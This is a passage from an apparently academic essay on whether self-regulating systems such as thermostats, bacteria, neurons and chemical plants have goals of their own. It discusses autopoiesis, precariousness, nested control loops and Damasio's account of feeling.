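Even if this argument excludes machines, it doesn't show that organisms have purposes, because its first two premises give only necessary conditions. To conclude that a bacterium has a purpose, Jonas also needs to claim that anything that must act to exist has needs, and that such needs are enough for purposes. He supported this by arguing that we are organisms too, and we know from our own hunger what it is to need something. Much of the later debate is about whether biology can support the claim without appealing to our own experience.

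### Self-production and its all-or-nothing norm

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described how organisms keep themselves in existence, without mentioning needs. They coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-production", for a network of processes that makes its own components. Their model was the single cell. Its enzymes make the materials of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and the reactions that would repair it stop.

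Such a network is operationally closed, because each process in it depends on other processes in the network and contributes to others in turn. It can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and expels waste.

Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless". They thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of a cell and not to the cell itself. Varela later changed his mind, as García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. In a 2002 paper, published after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to argue that life has an "intrinsic teleology", meaning that organisms are by nature directed at ends. Enactivism, the approach to the mind that Varela helped to found, treats cognition as something a creature does in its surroundings rather than as building an inner picture of them. Enactivists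 took much from autopoiesis, although Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) caution that the key later ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone gives an organism too crude a standard. A well-fed bacterium produces itself, and so does a starving one until it dies, so both meet the standard fully. Because the standard is all or nothing, it can't explain why more sugar is better for the bacterium than less, or why a slow leak is worse than no leak.

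Di Paolo's remedy was to add adaptivity. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the edge of its viability region, and act to slow or reverse the dangerous changes. Suppose two cells survive when their water suddenly becomes saltier. The first has a membrane strong enough to withstand the change. The second detects that it is losing water and makes substances that draw water back in. Both are robust, but only the second is adaptive. Di Paolo writes in a later paper, quoted by García-Valdecasas, that the system needs "access to how it currently stands" in relation to the point at which it would cease to exist.

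In Di Paolo's account, an organism's dependence on its own activity determines which changes are dangerous to it, and the organism deals with those changes through adaptivity, which is a kind of regulation. Regulation therefore still has a role in this account, contrary to the last step of the thermostat objection, according to which any further condition would make regulation redundant.

### Enabling a process and controlling it

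An account of mutual dependence must specify which effects count, because almost any two things in a house affect each other. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, report that Di Paolo and Thompson used a thermostat to distinguish contextual effects from enabling ones in the 2014 version of their chapter. Resetting the target temperature changes how the thermostat regulates, so the target has only a contextual effect on the process. The electricity supply *enables* the process, because regulation stops altogether if someone unplugs the thermostat.

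*The Enactive Approach*, a post by Evan Thompson, explains operational closure with a diagram. A scientist draws a circle for each process and an arrow wherever one process enables another. A group of processes is operationally closed if every process in it has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member. Sunlight enables the processes in a leaf, but no arrow leads back from the leaf to the sun, so the sun is outside the group.

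A process in an operationally closed network is precarious if it "will stop or run down" without the enabling relations that the network provides. Di Paolo and Thompson add that a process is not precarious if outside support alone would keep it going after the rest of the network disappeared. They consider a system autonomous, or self-governing in the sense that matters for having a mind, only if it is both operationally closed and precarious.

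The second requirement is needed because closure is a formal property, which patterns in a computer model may have. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine one such pattern, the glider in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, and a glider is a group of five "on" squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. An obstacle can break the glider up, but the rule that moves it never wears out, and the glider uses no fuel. Because a pattern can be easy to destroy without having to do any work to stay in existence, Beer and Di Paolo separate three kinds of fragility within precariousness, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

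### A cell that can fail and recover

In 2014 Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert turned these ideas into a formal model, in which a simulated metabolism is coupled to a mechanism for swimming towards food. A simpler equation than theirs is enough to show the main idea. Let x be the amount of metabolic machinery in a cell and f the food supply, in arbitrary units:

dx/dt = f x²/(1 + x²) − x

The first term is the rate at which the machinery makes more of itself, and the second is the rate at which it decays. When x is small, the parts are too sparse to work together, so production falls faster than decay as x decreases. When x is large, production levels off because food limits it.

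If f is 2.5, production equals decay at x = 0.5 and at x = 2. A cell that starts above 0.5 moves towards 2 and stays there, while one that starts below 0.5 dwindles to nothing. With this much food, the viability region is everything above 0.5. That threshold follows from the way the cell makes itself, not from a target written into the equation.

A cell at 0.4 is still alive, but it will die if nothing changes. Barandiaran and Egbert call such states the precarious region, which is a narrower use of the word than Di Paolo and Thompson's. They define the *normative field* as the change in the environment that would bring the system back into its viable region. In the example, a cell with x below 1 stops shrinking when

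f = x + 1/x

For a cell at 0.4, the food supply f must rise from 2.5 to just over 2.9, so the field is about 0.4. For a cell at 0.25, it must rise to 4.25, so the field is 1.75. A cell that is already viable needs no change, so its field is zero. The field therefore comes in degrees, which self-production did not, and it allows for failures from which the cell can recover if conditions improve in time. The cell at 0.4 will live if it reaches a place where f is 3, but if it shrinks to 0.35 first, it will need an f of about 3.2 and that place will no longer be enough.

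On their definition, behaviour counts as norm-following if its effect is positively correlated with the normative field. Swimming to richer water therefore qualifies when the cell is short of food. The definition is broad, since a cell that always swam towards food would meet it even if its swimming did not depend on how close it was to death. Di Paolo's adaptivity also requires the response to depend on where the cell's own state is heading.

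Nobody stored the model neuron's set point either, but its equation described only how its firing rate returned to 4 Hz and did not make the neuron shrink or disappear at 3 Hz. The model cell has a standard of success because there is a value below which it ceases to exist. A value that it merely moved towards would not give it such a standard.

### A thermostat that needs its own heat

An ordinary wall thermostat does not meet Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. It goes on working if the room freezes. It would stop regulating without electricity, but it does nothing to keep the power station running.

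The matter becomes harder if the thermostat runs on a battery that stops supplying current below 5°C, and the heating stays off whenever the thermostat has no power. In the house described earlier, it is 20°C indoors and −5°C outside. The heater warms the room, the warm room keeps the battery working, the battery powers the thermostat, and the thermostat runs the heater. If someone turned the heater off, the room would cool to 5°C in just over seven and a half hours and the battery would fail. Turning the heater back on the next morning would not help, because the thermostat would have no power to run it, and the room would settle at −5°C.

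In winter, then, this thermostat regulates a condition on which its own ability to regulate depends. Like the model cell, the house has two stable states, one with a working thermostat and one with a dead one. The heater also responds in the right direction, warming the room when the temperature is falling towards the edge of the viability region.

On a summer night at 15°C, the heater may still run, but the battery would work without it. Under the test about outside support, the thermostat's regulation is then no longer precarious, though it becomes precarious again in autumn. Few people will believe that the device gains a goal of its own each autumn and loses it each spring when nothing inside it has changed.

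A defender can reply that the battery only stops and would work again if warmed, so the thermostat was never at risk of destruction. The distinction is fair, but the definition includes the words "stop or run down", and some organisms can stop too. Bacteria of the genus *Bacillus* can form dry spores whose metabolism almost halts for years and resumes when conditions improve. Jonas's contrast between machines that can rest and organisms that can't is therefore less sharp than he made it.

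The defender could also require that the regulator's parts be destroyed, and not just stop working, when regulation fails. But an engineer could power the thermostat with a battery that cracks irreparably when it freezes. By keeping the room warm, the thermostat would then protect one of its own parts from destruction, and most people would still not think that it had anything to lose.

Unlike both versions, a bacterium makes the parts it protects. Its metabolism builds the membrane, the enzymes and the motors that turn its flagella, the filaments it swims with. Swimming brings it food, which supplies the metabolism. It steers by a simple comparison of the present concentration of sugar with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration has risen, the cell keeps going. Otherwise it is likely to tumble and set off in a new direction.

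A bacterium in rich broth doesn't need to swim, just as the battery thermostat doesn't need to run the heating in summer. But the bacterium must keep repairing its membrane in any broth. The thermostat depends on its own activity only in certain weather, while the bacterium depends on some of its activity whenever it is actively living. This seems to be the most important difference between them, and it comes more from self-production than from the shape of the control loop.

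### Whether a neuron regulates its firing for itself

A neuron is also a living cell that builds its own parts, so as a whole it passes the definition about as well as a bacterium does. But the argument from neurons is about one particular thing they regulate. It needs these steps:

1. A system has a goal of its own if it regulates something on which its existence depends.
2. A neuron regulates its average firing rate.
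3. A neuron's existence depends on keeping that rate near its set point.
4. So a neuron has a goal of its own, which is to keep its rate near its set point.

The third step is the doubtful one. Extreme firing rates can be fatal. Prolonged excitation can let in enough calcium to kill a neuron, and developing neurons that receive too little activity are more likely to die. A neuron's viability region therefore has limits, but it doesn't follow that a rate of 2 Hz threatens a neuron whose set point is 4 Hz.

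Several of the experiments already described suggest that neurons can survive without returning to their set points. In the mouse visual cortex, Barnes and colleagues found many excitatory neurons that were still alive to record but had not regained their activity after the loss of an eye. The hippocampal cultures that received CNQX were also still firing after two days, although their rate had not recovered. These studies did not set out to measure survival, and months at the wrong rate might kill a neuron, but the results give no sign that cells die as soon as their firing regulation fails.

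A narrow range of excitability makes more sense if it serves the animal rather than the neuron. In Miller and Cannon's simulations, a neuron that was too excitable or not excitable enough passed on almost no information about its input. That is bad for an animal that needs to see, but the neuron can keep consuming glucose.

A defender can answer that what is good for the animal is good for the neuron, because the neuron dies when the animal does. An animal that sees badly finds less food, its blood carries less glucose, and its neurons starve. This loop of enabling relations is real, but it runs through the muscles, the gut and the heart, so the precarious system is the animal, and the neuron is one of its parts. Each neuron also contributes so little on its own that a rat can lose one cell from its visual cortex without going hungry.

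Programmed cell death makes it even harder to treat survival as the aim of a neuron's activity. In many parts of the developing nervous system, a large share of the neurons activate their own machinery for dying, which benefits the animal. These deaths would be an enormous failure of regulation if everything a neuron did served its own survival, but they are easy to understand if its activity serves the animal.

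A culture dish allows a cleaner test because neurons can live in it without the animal. Researchers could disable the slow adjustment of channels and receptors in some neurons, let their firing rates wander within the range that normal neurons sometimes reach, and count how many survive for a few months. If they die sooner than neurons that still regulate, firing-rate homeostasis helps neurons survive. If they live as long, the regulation is still precarious in the sense that it stops when the cell dies, but the cell doesn't depend on the regulation, and the argument from neurons requires dependence in both directions.

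### Closed circuits, candle flames and chemical cycles

Precariousness matters so much because closure alone excludes so little. Villalobos and Dewhurst show this by imagining a thermostat with its sensor in one house and its radiator in another. The sensor affects the radiator through a wire, but the radiator has no effect on the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator's heat reaches the sensor through the air, which does the same job as the wire in the opposite direction, so the circuit is functionally closed. We call the sensor the input and the radiator the output because we care about warm rooms, but an observer could equally treat the radiator as receiving input through the wire. On their account, an animal's nervous system is closed in the same way, since what the animal senses and how it moves depend on each other.

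They make a similar point about self-determination, which enactivists also require. Following Maturana, they argue that the structure of any physical system determines how it responds to what happens to it, so if self-determination means only this, every machine has it. For example, a touch that wakes a phone changes nothing in a marble table, and pressing a button on a washing machine starts the wash without specifying what the drum does.

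An enactivist can answer the point about closure by requiring that the parts of the loop enable one another to work. In an ordinary house the radiator changes the state of the sensor, but the sensor doesn't need the radiator's heat to work. Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge that enabling is a stronger relation than control, and they treat precariousness as a separate requirement. They also think a computing machine could meet this second requirement, at least to some degree, if its computations secured its own energy. Their analysis therefore refutes any claim that a closed sensorimotor loop is enough for autonomy, but it doesn't refute the claim that closure and precariousness together are enough.

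Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, ask instead how any loop could give rise to a direction. Thompson had argued that sugar is food only in relation to a bacterium's metabolism, so the bacterium gives its surroundings a significance that chemistry alone does not. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is just as selective. It burns using the oxygen in the air and not the nitrogen or argon, yet nobody thinks that oxygen appears valuable to the flame. Closure does not help either, because a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. If the environment is one link in a closed circuit, nothing in the circuit makes the other links point at it.

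Maturana concluded that organisms conserve themselves without any purpose, and that only an observer divides the circuit into a creature and its world. Villalobos and Ward find this more consistent than the enactivist view, but don't claim to have shown that it is true. They also allow that selectivity and closure might together produce what neither produces alone, and the candle example supports their view that enactivists owe an explanation of how.

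Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside, but it offers the enactivist's best reply. A bacterium that runs short of sugar turns and swims elsewhere, while a flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks and goes out. The flame also helps answer the thermostat objection itself. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour makes more heat, so the flame depends on its own activity about as completely as anything does. If precariousness were enough for having a goal on the enactivist account, the flame should have one. Almost nobody thinks it does, and a plausible reason is that it doesn't regulate its way out of danger.

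Candles blur this distinction slightly. The braided wick of a modern candle curls over as it burns, and its tip burns away when it reaches the hot edge of the flame. A wick that grows too long therefore trims itself, and this negative feedback helps keep the flame steady. Like the battery thermostat, the candle combines a little regulation with a little precariousness, and it is no more convincing as an example of something with goals.

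García-Valdecasas raises the objection with an example closer to life than a thermostat. In an autocatalytic set, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up that of C, and C speeds up that of A. Such sets occur in chemistry without any organism. The reactions depend on one another and together produce more of their own components, so García-Valdecasas argues that they meet the definition of autopoiesis in everything except a physical boundary. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets, arguing that a container the reactions did not make determines where they take place. But Varela also said that a definition of life should describe a process rather than the materials involved, so García-Valdecasas finds the exclusion somewhat arbitrary.

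Maturana and Varela have a good answer to this. A membrane is a material thing, but making one is a process that changes how all the other processes run. In an open pond, A, B and C drift apart and the cycle slows down. A cell prevents this by producing the barrier that keeps them together. Reactions in a chemist's flask depend on the glass but do nothing to maintain it.

His other point, that autocatalysis has no beneficiary, is harder to answer. The new molecules of A are distinct from the old ones, so the old ones gain nothing. The "type" of molecule and the "set" are abstractions, which can't benefit from anything. The reactions also use up the materials they need to continue. A membrane holds the molecules together, but it is not obvious why that should create someone who benefits.

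### From "would cease" to "matters to it"

Everyone in this debate can agree that a bacterium would cease to exist if it stopped repairing its membrane. The disputed claim is that its survival therefore matters to it, in a sense that would make survival the bacterium's own goal. (Whether the bacterium feels anything is a further question.) The argument has to run something like this:

1. The bacterium will continue to exist only if it does certain things.
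2. So doing those things is good for the bacterium.
3. The bacterium regulates itself so as to do them.
4. So the bacterium has its own continuation as a goal.

The second line does not follow from the first. A patch of rust spreads only while the iron stays damp, but we don't infer that damp is good for the rust, except in the sense that it makes more rust. "If the iron dries, the rust will stop spreading" is a conditional statement about chemistry. To get a norm from it, we need a reason to count stopping as a failure.

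Jonas's reason was that we know need from the inside. This argument has some force for animals like us. It is much weaker for bacteria, which have a metabolism but lack almost everything else that goes with human hunger. It also cannot help a theorist who hopes to explain mind by metabolism, because it starts from the experience of a creature that already has a mind. Sachs (2022) argues that enactivists who want a scientific research programme should use Jonas's argument very carefully, if at all.

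Sachs recommends the organisational account, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have developed. They describe an organism as a set of constraints, which are structures such as membranes and enzymes that channel the flow of matter and energy. Each constraint exists only because the others help to maintain it. A biologist can therefore explain why an organism exists by pointing to what it does. The heart's pumping, for example, helps to explain why the heart still exists, because the heart would soon receive no blood if it stopped pumping. On this account, a system can have a purpose without an observer or any feeling, as long as its effects help to explain why it persists.

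García-Valdecasas thinks this account gets a great deal right but assumes the crucial step, that organisms have an "orientation to some good". He argues that a closed set of constraints doesn't by itself supply one. He prefers the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics. Its simplest case, the autogen, joins an autocatalytic cycle to a shell that assembles itself from the cycle's by-products. The shell encloses the catalysts before they use up their materials. If it breaks, the reactions restart and produce another shell. Each process stops the other from destroying the conditions they both need, and García-Valdecasas regards the resulting unit as something that can benefit.

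The autogen is a better candidate for a beneficiary than a loose chemical cycle, because it is a single, lasting object that its own processes restore. But his own complaint still applies, since someone who doubts that continued existence is good for a set of mutually supporting constraints can equally doubt that it is good for an autogen. The theory explains how an autogen comes to preserve itself, but the claim that this preservation is a benefit is a separate addition.

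One could settle the matter by defining "good for a system" as whatever helps the system continue. This definition is harmless, and biologists may find it useful. But it also makes warmth good for the battery thermostat in January and oxygen good for the flame, so calling something good for a system no longer suggests that it matters to the system.

Organisms also do things that are bad for them by this definition. Some strains of *E. coli* make a toxin called colicin, which a cell releases by bursting. The cell dies, and the toxin kills competing strains but not the cell's relatives, which are immune to it. Natural selection easily explains this behaviour. But if a cell's norms derive from its own continuation, bursting is a malfunction, unless the system whose continuation counts is the colony or the lineage. Enactivists sometimes apply the idea of autonomy to colonies, but then the same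 bacterium can belong to two systems whose norms conflict, and its metabolism alone does not determine which norms it is following when it bursts.

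## Control loops nested across timescales

A household thermostat has one control loop, while a neuron has many that work at different speeds. Within about a second, slow inactivation of its sodium channels restrains its firing. Over about a minute, ion pumps can do the same after a burst of activity. Over hours and days, the cell changes how many channels it makes and how strongly its synapses respond. Perhaps a mind requires regulation on several timescales at once, in which case a thermostat is too simple to have one.

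Nested control requires a slower loop that adjusts the set point, gain or parts of a faster one. A house with a separate thermostat in every room has many loops but no such slower loop. The neuron seems to meet this requirement at least partly. Over days, it can change the number of sodium channels that restrain its firing within a second, so the slow loop affects the strength of the fast one.

### Two fast controllers in a frog's neurons

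In *Neuron populations use variable combinations of short-term feedback mechanisms*, Pellizzari, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied brainstem neurons that control airflow into a bullfrog's lungs. After they stimulated a neuron strongly for ten seconds, its membrane voltage stayed unusually negative for up to a minute, which made the neuron less likely to fire.

Two mechanisms produced this dip. One is a sodium pump that speeds up when firing has let sodium build up inside the cell. It expels three sodium ions for every two potassium ions it brings in, so it carries net positive charge out. The other is the potassium channel Kv7, which passes more current after the membrane voltage has been raised for several seconds, even if the cell has not fired.

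The researchers could tell the mechanisms apart because opening a channel lowers the membrane's electrical resistance and running a pump does not. In 43 neurons, resistance fell after stimulation by between almost nothing and 40%. When the researchers prevented the neurons from firing, the voltage dip shrank in cells whose resistance had stayed steady but persisted in cells whose resistance had fallen. Blocking the pump or the Kv7 channel with drugs confirmed the pattern. The neurons ranged from those with strong pump feedback and weak Kv7 feedback to those with the reverse.

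Pellizzari and colleagues then gave 14 neurons a current that mimicked their input during the frog's breathing. In some cells, blocking the pump progressively increased firing, and blocking Kv7 afterwards had less effect. Other cells depended mainly on Kv7. Neither drug changed the voltage of silent neurons much, so both mechanisms respond to activity rather than inhibiting the cell constantly.

The researchers distinguish this rapid feedback from homeostatic plasticity, which restores activity after a large disturbance. They suggest that the mixture protects the population, though they did not test this. The pump consumes ATP, so if energy ran short, the neurons that rely on Kv7 could still restrain their firing.

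They also speculate that a slower, activity-dependent process guides each cell towards its own combination. Across 19 neurons, messenger RNA levels for the pump and two Kv7 components rose and fell together, although the working mechanisms varied in opposite directions. Something between the RNA and the proteins must reverse the relationship. If firing influences that process, a slow loop sets the strength of two fast ones. So far, the evidence that the fast loops work side by side is much better than the evidence that a slower loop controls them.

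### When two loops pull against each other

Extra loops can make control worse, as they did in O'Leary and colleagues' simulated neuron with two calcium targets. The same thing happens if two integral controllers adjust a neuron's firing rate, one with a target of 3 Hz and the other with a target of 5 Hz. Let x and y be the amounts they add to the rate, with time in days:

r = 4 + x + y
dx/dt = 3 − r
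dy/dt = 5 − r

The neuron begins at 4 Hz, with x and y both at zero. This rate is 1 Hz above the first controller's target, so x falls by 1 Hz per day. It is 1 Hz below the second controller's target, so y rises by 1 Hz per day. These changes cancel, and the rate stays at 4 Hz. After ten days x is −10 Hz and y is +10 Hz, and both are still growing in magnitude.

Control engineers call this wind-up. Someone who recorded only the firing rate would see it regulated very well at a value that is neither controller's set point. In a real cell, the corrections would eventually reach a physical limit. If x cannot fall any further, y keeps rising until the rate reaches 5 Hz, and the neuron appears to have changed its set point for no reason.

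Two proportional controllers would instead settle on a compromise, because their corrections do not accumulate. Similarly, the frog's pump and Kv7 channels probably avoid wind-up because their effects fade within about a minute rather than building up for days.

Giving the integral controllers the same target is a poor solution. If both aim for 4 Hz, they can stop at x = 0 and y = 0, but also at x = −10 and y = +10. Cannon and Miller (2017) point out in *Stable Control of Firing Rate Mean and Variance by Dual Homeostatic Mechanisms* that such a neuron could end up with arbitrarily strong or weak synapses, depending on where it started. Any slight difference between the targets would also bring back the wind-up.

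### Controlling the mean and the variance

Cannon and Miller found that two integral controllers can cooperate if the neuron's input varies and the controllers respond to different features of its firing. In their main example, one controller adjusts the neuron's excitability x, which shifts its firing rate up or down, and the other adjusts the strength g of its synapses, which multiplies the input I. A simplified version is

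r = g I + x
dx/dt = K₁ (4 − r)
dg/dt = K₂ (25 − r²)

The first controller has a target firing rate of 4 Hz. The second has a target of 5 Hz but compares the square of the firing rate, r, with the square of its target. Both are much slower than the changes in input, so they respond to long-run averages. The first stops drifting when the average of r is 4, and the second when the average of r² is 25. The variance of the firing rate is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or 25 − 16 = 9. Both controllers therefore stop drifting when the neuron fires at an average of 4 Hz with a standard deviation of 3 Hz.

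Suppose the input switches between 1 and 3 every second. The controllers settle at g = 3 and x = −2, and the neuron alternates between 1 and 7 Hz. If the input then starts alternating between 2 and 3, its swings are half as large. The controllers now settle at g = 6 and x = −11, which again gives 1 and 7 Hz. With only the excitability controller, the average would return to 4 Hz, but the neuron would alternate between 2.5 and 5.5 Hz and so distinguish less sharply between the two inputs.

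The controllers can cooperate only if the firing rate varies quickly compared with them, because a steady rate cannot be 4 Hz and 5 Hz at once. At most one controller can respond linearly to the rate, since otherwise both would regulate the same average. In this example, the controller that responds to the square of the rate must also have the higher target. If the targets were reversed, the variance would have to be 16 − 25 = −9, which is impossible, and in Cannon and Miller's model the synapses would shrink to nothing.

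The last condition is that each controller must adjust the right effector. Suppose the neuron's average rate is too low but its swings are too large, so it needs greater excitability and weaker synapses. If the effectors were swapped, the low average would strengthen the synapses and the large swings would reduce excitability, so both corrections would go the wrong way.

Cannon and Miller turn this into a general test. Let μ be the mean firing rate and ν its variance, and let F and G be the functions of the rate that the excitability and synaptic controllers respond to. Assume that each controller provides negative feedback by itself and that F and G have constant second derivatives over the relevant rates. A resting point is stable if, at that point,

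(∂μ/∂x · ∂ν/∂g − ∂μ/∂g · ∂ν/∂x) (G″/G′ − F″/F′) > 0

Changing x shifts every rate equally, so it affects the mean but not the variance, and ∂ν/∂x is zero. Raising g increases the variance, so the first bracket is positive. The second bracket must then be positive too, so G must curve upwards more strongly than F. With F = r and G = r², the second bracket equals 1/μ, or 0.25 in the example. Swapping F and G makes it negative and the resting point unstable.

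It is uncertain whether real neurons do this. Miller and Cannon explain that the chemical steps between firing and its corrections smooth the signal. Smoothing tenth-of-a-second fluctuations over about ten seconds reduces the signal's standard deviation about tenfold, leaving little variance for the second controller to detect. A steep chemical response can help. Calmodulin, a protein that detects calcium in many of these pathways, is fully active only when it has bound four calcium ions, so its activity can rise much more steeply than the calcium level does. In a simulation, a model neuron with this kind of steep response adapted to a 25-fold range of input variance, but without it the controllers wound up.

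A neuron's control loops are hard to count, and there may be fewer of them than the things it adjusts. A cell that adjusts both its synapses and its ion channels may have one controller with two effectors or two separate controllers, depending on whether the error accumulates before or after the pathways divide. Miller and Cannon propose measuring CaMKIV, an enzyme that calcium helps to activate, while a neuron recovers from a disturbance. If the enzyme's activity returns to its old level as firing recovers, that would support two controllers. If it stays at a new level, the enzyme is probably accumulating the error for a single controller.

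### Cascades in houses and chemical plants

Engineers deliberately nest loops in cascade control, where a slow outer loop sets the target of a fast inner one. In some domestic heating, a controller in the living room raises or lowers the target temperature of the radiator water, and a faster loop in the boiler adjusts the flame to reach it. The two loops do not build up opposing corrections, because the outer loop changes the inner loop's target instead of competing with it.

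Nested loops usually need to run on well-separated timescales. NPTEL's *Cascade Control*, a lecture from an Indian online engineering course, advises tuning the inner loop first and designing the outer one around it, and says a cascade has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster. A wide gap lets the engineer treat the inner loop as if it had already reached its target. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2023) describes relying on this separation as a classical approach to designing interconnected controllers, but proposes another that does not need such a wide gap.

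Large chemical plants nest control loops much more deeply. A plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops (Skogestad, 2004, *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*). Engineers usually arrange them in layers: regulatory control acts over seconds, supervisory control over minutes, local optimisation over hours, site-wide optimisation over days and scheduling over weeks. Each layer computes set points for the one below it.

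In a distillation column that separates alcohol from water, steam heats the bottom, alcohol vapour rises, and water with a trace of alcohol drains away. The column has trays at different heights, and the temperature of a tray near the bottom indicates how much alcohol remains there. If the pressure in the steam pipe drops, a flow controller detects within seconds that less steam is arriving and opens the valve further, before the tray cools noticeably.

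Later the incoming mixture becomes richer in alcohol. The tray cools from 95°C to 94°C even though the steam flow is on target, because a mixture with more alcohol boils at a lower temperature. A temperature controller raises the flow controller's target from 2.0 to 2.2 tonnes of steam an hour, and the tray warms up again. Then an analyser measures 0.8% alcohol in the waste water instead of the intended 0.5%. A supervisory controller raises the tray's target to 96°C, so the temperature controller raises the steam target again.

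Once an hour, an optimiser compares the value of the lost alcohol with the cost of the steam needed to recover it. If steam has become expensive, the optimiser may raise the permitted loss to 0.7%. The change passes down through the layers until the valve closes slightly.

This column has slow loops that set the targets of faster ones, as the proposal requires, but hardly anyone would say it has a mind. Someone who used nesting to exclude the thermostat would therefore face the same objection about the column. A critic could also cite Ashby's Homeostat, whose switches formed a slow loop around the fast movements of its magnets.

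A defender could reply that the column's owners set its purposes. Skogestad's design procedure does begin by having people define what the plant should achieve, preferably as a single cost to minimise. But the defence then depends on where the highest target comes from, and no longer on the number of layers beneath it.

The number of layers also depends partly on how engineers choose to organise their calculations. Skogestad considers replacing the hierarchy with one large optimising controller but rejects the idea, chiefly because such a controller would cost too much to model and tune. In principle, a single program that received all the column's measurements could calculate the same valve positions as the separate layers. If nesting by itself gave the column goals, rewriting the software could remove them without changing how any valve moves. A defender may accept this, since it is reasonable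 to think that a mind depends on internal organisation as well as behaviour, but must then say which kind of organisation matters and why.

### Control without a controller at the top

Layering is common in both organisms and machines. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) includes bacteria and human movement among its examples of layered control, alongside power systems and robots. A stronger version of the proposal must therefore identify a feature of how organisms arrange their loops that ordinary machines lack.

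Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, offer a candidate, though they use it to explain physiology and don't propose it as a test for minds. They distinguish production mechanisms, which carry out tasks such as digesting food and building proteins, from control mechanisms, which register conditions and change how other mechanisms operate. In a company or an industrial plant, control usually forms a pyramid with a single authority at the top. They argue that organisms instead have a "heterarchy", a network in which controllers influence one another without clear levels or a single controller over the rest.

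The term "heterarchy" comes from Warren McCulloch, who used it in 1945 for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Bechtel and Bich think evolution would likely produce circular arrangements of control as well. It adds controllers and connections a few at a time, and keeps an addition if the organism can still maintain itself. The result may be several controllers with overlapping tasks, so that when one fails, others can partly make up for it.

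Temperature regulation is their main example. A rat with damage to the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that Hammel had likened to a thermostat, has impaired automatic responses to heat and cold. It can still respond through behaviour, so other parts of its nervous system must be able to sense and regulate temperature. This is good evidence against a single controller but weaker evidence against a hierarchy, because the physiologist Satinoff, who described such experiments in 1978, concluded that higher regions coordinate lower ones, which can keep working when the higher regions are lost. Later researchers found largely separate circuits for different responses, such as shivering and widening the blood vessels of the skin, which fits a heterarchy better.

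Machines can also work without a controller at the top. Three rooms might each have a thermostat normally set to 20°C. If the kitchen is one degree too cold, the hall's thermostat raises its target by half a degree. The hall affects the bedroom in the same way, and the bedroom affects the kitchen. No thermostat controls the whole system, yet all three rooms can settle at 20°C. This is a very small heterarchy, but it is no more plausible as a system with goals of its own than the single thermostat. On a larger scale, computers that share an internet connection can each slow their transmissions when data goes missing, which prevents congestion without a central controller.

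Besides describing a circular arrangement, Bechtel and Bich hold that the components of an organism make, repair and supply one another. Neither the three thermostats nor the distillation column does this. The optimiser sends the temperature controller a new target but does not build the controller, and a technician has to replace a worn-out pump.

In a neuron, the slow control loop works through the same machinery that replaces worn-out ion channels. This helps explain why the neuron's control is nested. A channel opens in a fraction of a millisecond, while making and installing a new one takes far longer, so a cell that regulates its own supply of channels will have a slow loop around a fast one.

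The difference between a neuron and a distillery therefore seems, again, to be self-maintenance and the precariousness that comes with it. Nesting still helps a cell adapt. A cell that replaced its channels at a fixed rate would maintain itself, but it could not make more of them in response to a lasting change in its input. Control over its own construction lets it find a new way to keep working when conditions change, but only because its slow loop can build and repair. The optimiser in the plant cannot do this, however many layers of control are below it.

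A thought experiment can separate the two conditions. Suppose a neuron can no longer make ion channels, so a researcher adjusts their number for it. Every hour she measures its average firing rate, calculates how many channels a healthy cell would have added or removed, and makes that change. The fast and slow loops have the same targets, speeds and effects as before, but the slow one now runs through the laboratory. Anyone who thinks the neuron has lost something that made its goals its own must be relying on self-maintenance, while those who think it has lost nothing need another reason to deny that the distillation column has goals too.

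## Whether regulation has anything to do with experience

A system could have goals of its own and still feel nothing, so even a successful account of goals would not settle whether the system has experience. Damasio, Solms and Seth are mainly concerned with experience, and none of them claims that every negative feedback loop feels something. Each adds a step between regulation and feeling, and the thermostat is useful mainly as a test of that step.

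### Damasio on feeling the body

Damasio thinks regulation is much older than feeling. Bacteria regulate themselves without a nervous system and, in his view, without feeling anything. Feelings appear in animals whose nervous systems also map the condition of the body. When an animal is short of water, its kidneys automatically retain more. Its brain registers the shortage too, and the animal feels thirsty. Thirst is unpleasant because the shortage is bad for the animal, and it prompts the animal to look for water, which the kidneys' response cannot do. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025), Damasio holds that core consciousness depends on integrating representations of the body's internal state with those of the outside world.

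*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, by the philosopher Catherine Wilson, lists the four features of organisms that Damasio calls a "blueprint and anchor" for a conscious mind: a boundary, an internal structure, an arrangement for regulating internal states, and a narrow range within which those states vary. A refrigerator has all four, with insulated walls, a compressor, a thermostat and an interior that stays between about 2 and 5°C. These features therefore can't be sufficient for a conscious mind, and Damasio doesn't need them to be. The refrigerator regulates its interior but has no further process that registers how it is doing and relates this to the kitchen around it. Damasio's dismissal of the thermostat analogy therefore seems fair for ordinary household devices.

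A self-driving car is a harder case. Its computers register the motor's temperature and the battery's charge, combine these readings with a map, and look for a charging station when the charge is low. If registering the state of a body and relating it to the surroundings were enough, the car would feel something like hunger. Damasio can reply that the car has no living body and that its sensors are too detached from what they measure. Many of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs lack an insulating sheath, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can affect them along their length. The body and its nerves constantly change each other, whereas a battery gauge barely affects the battery.

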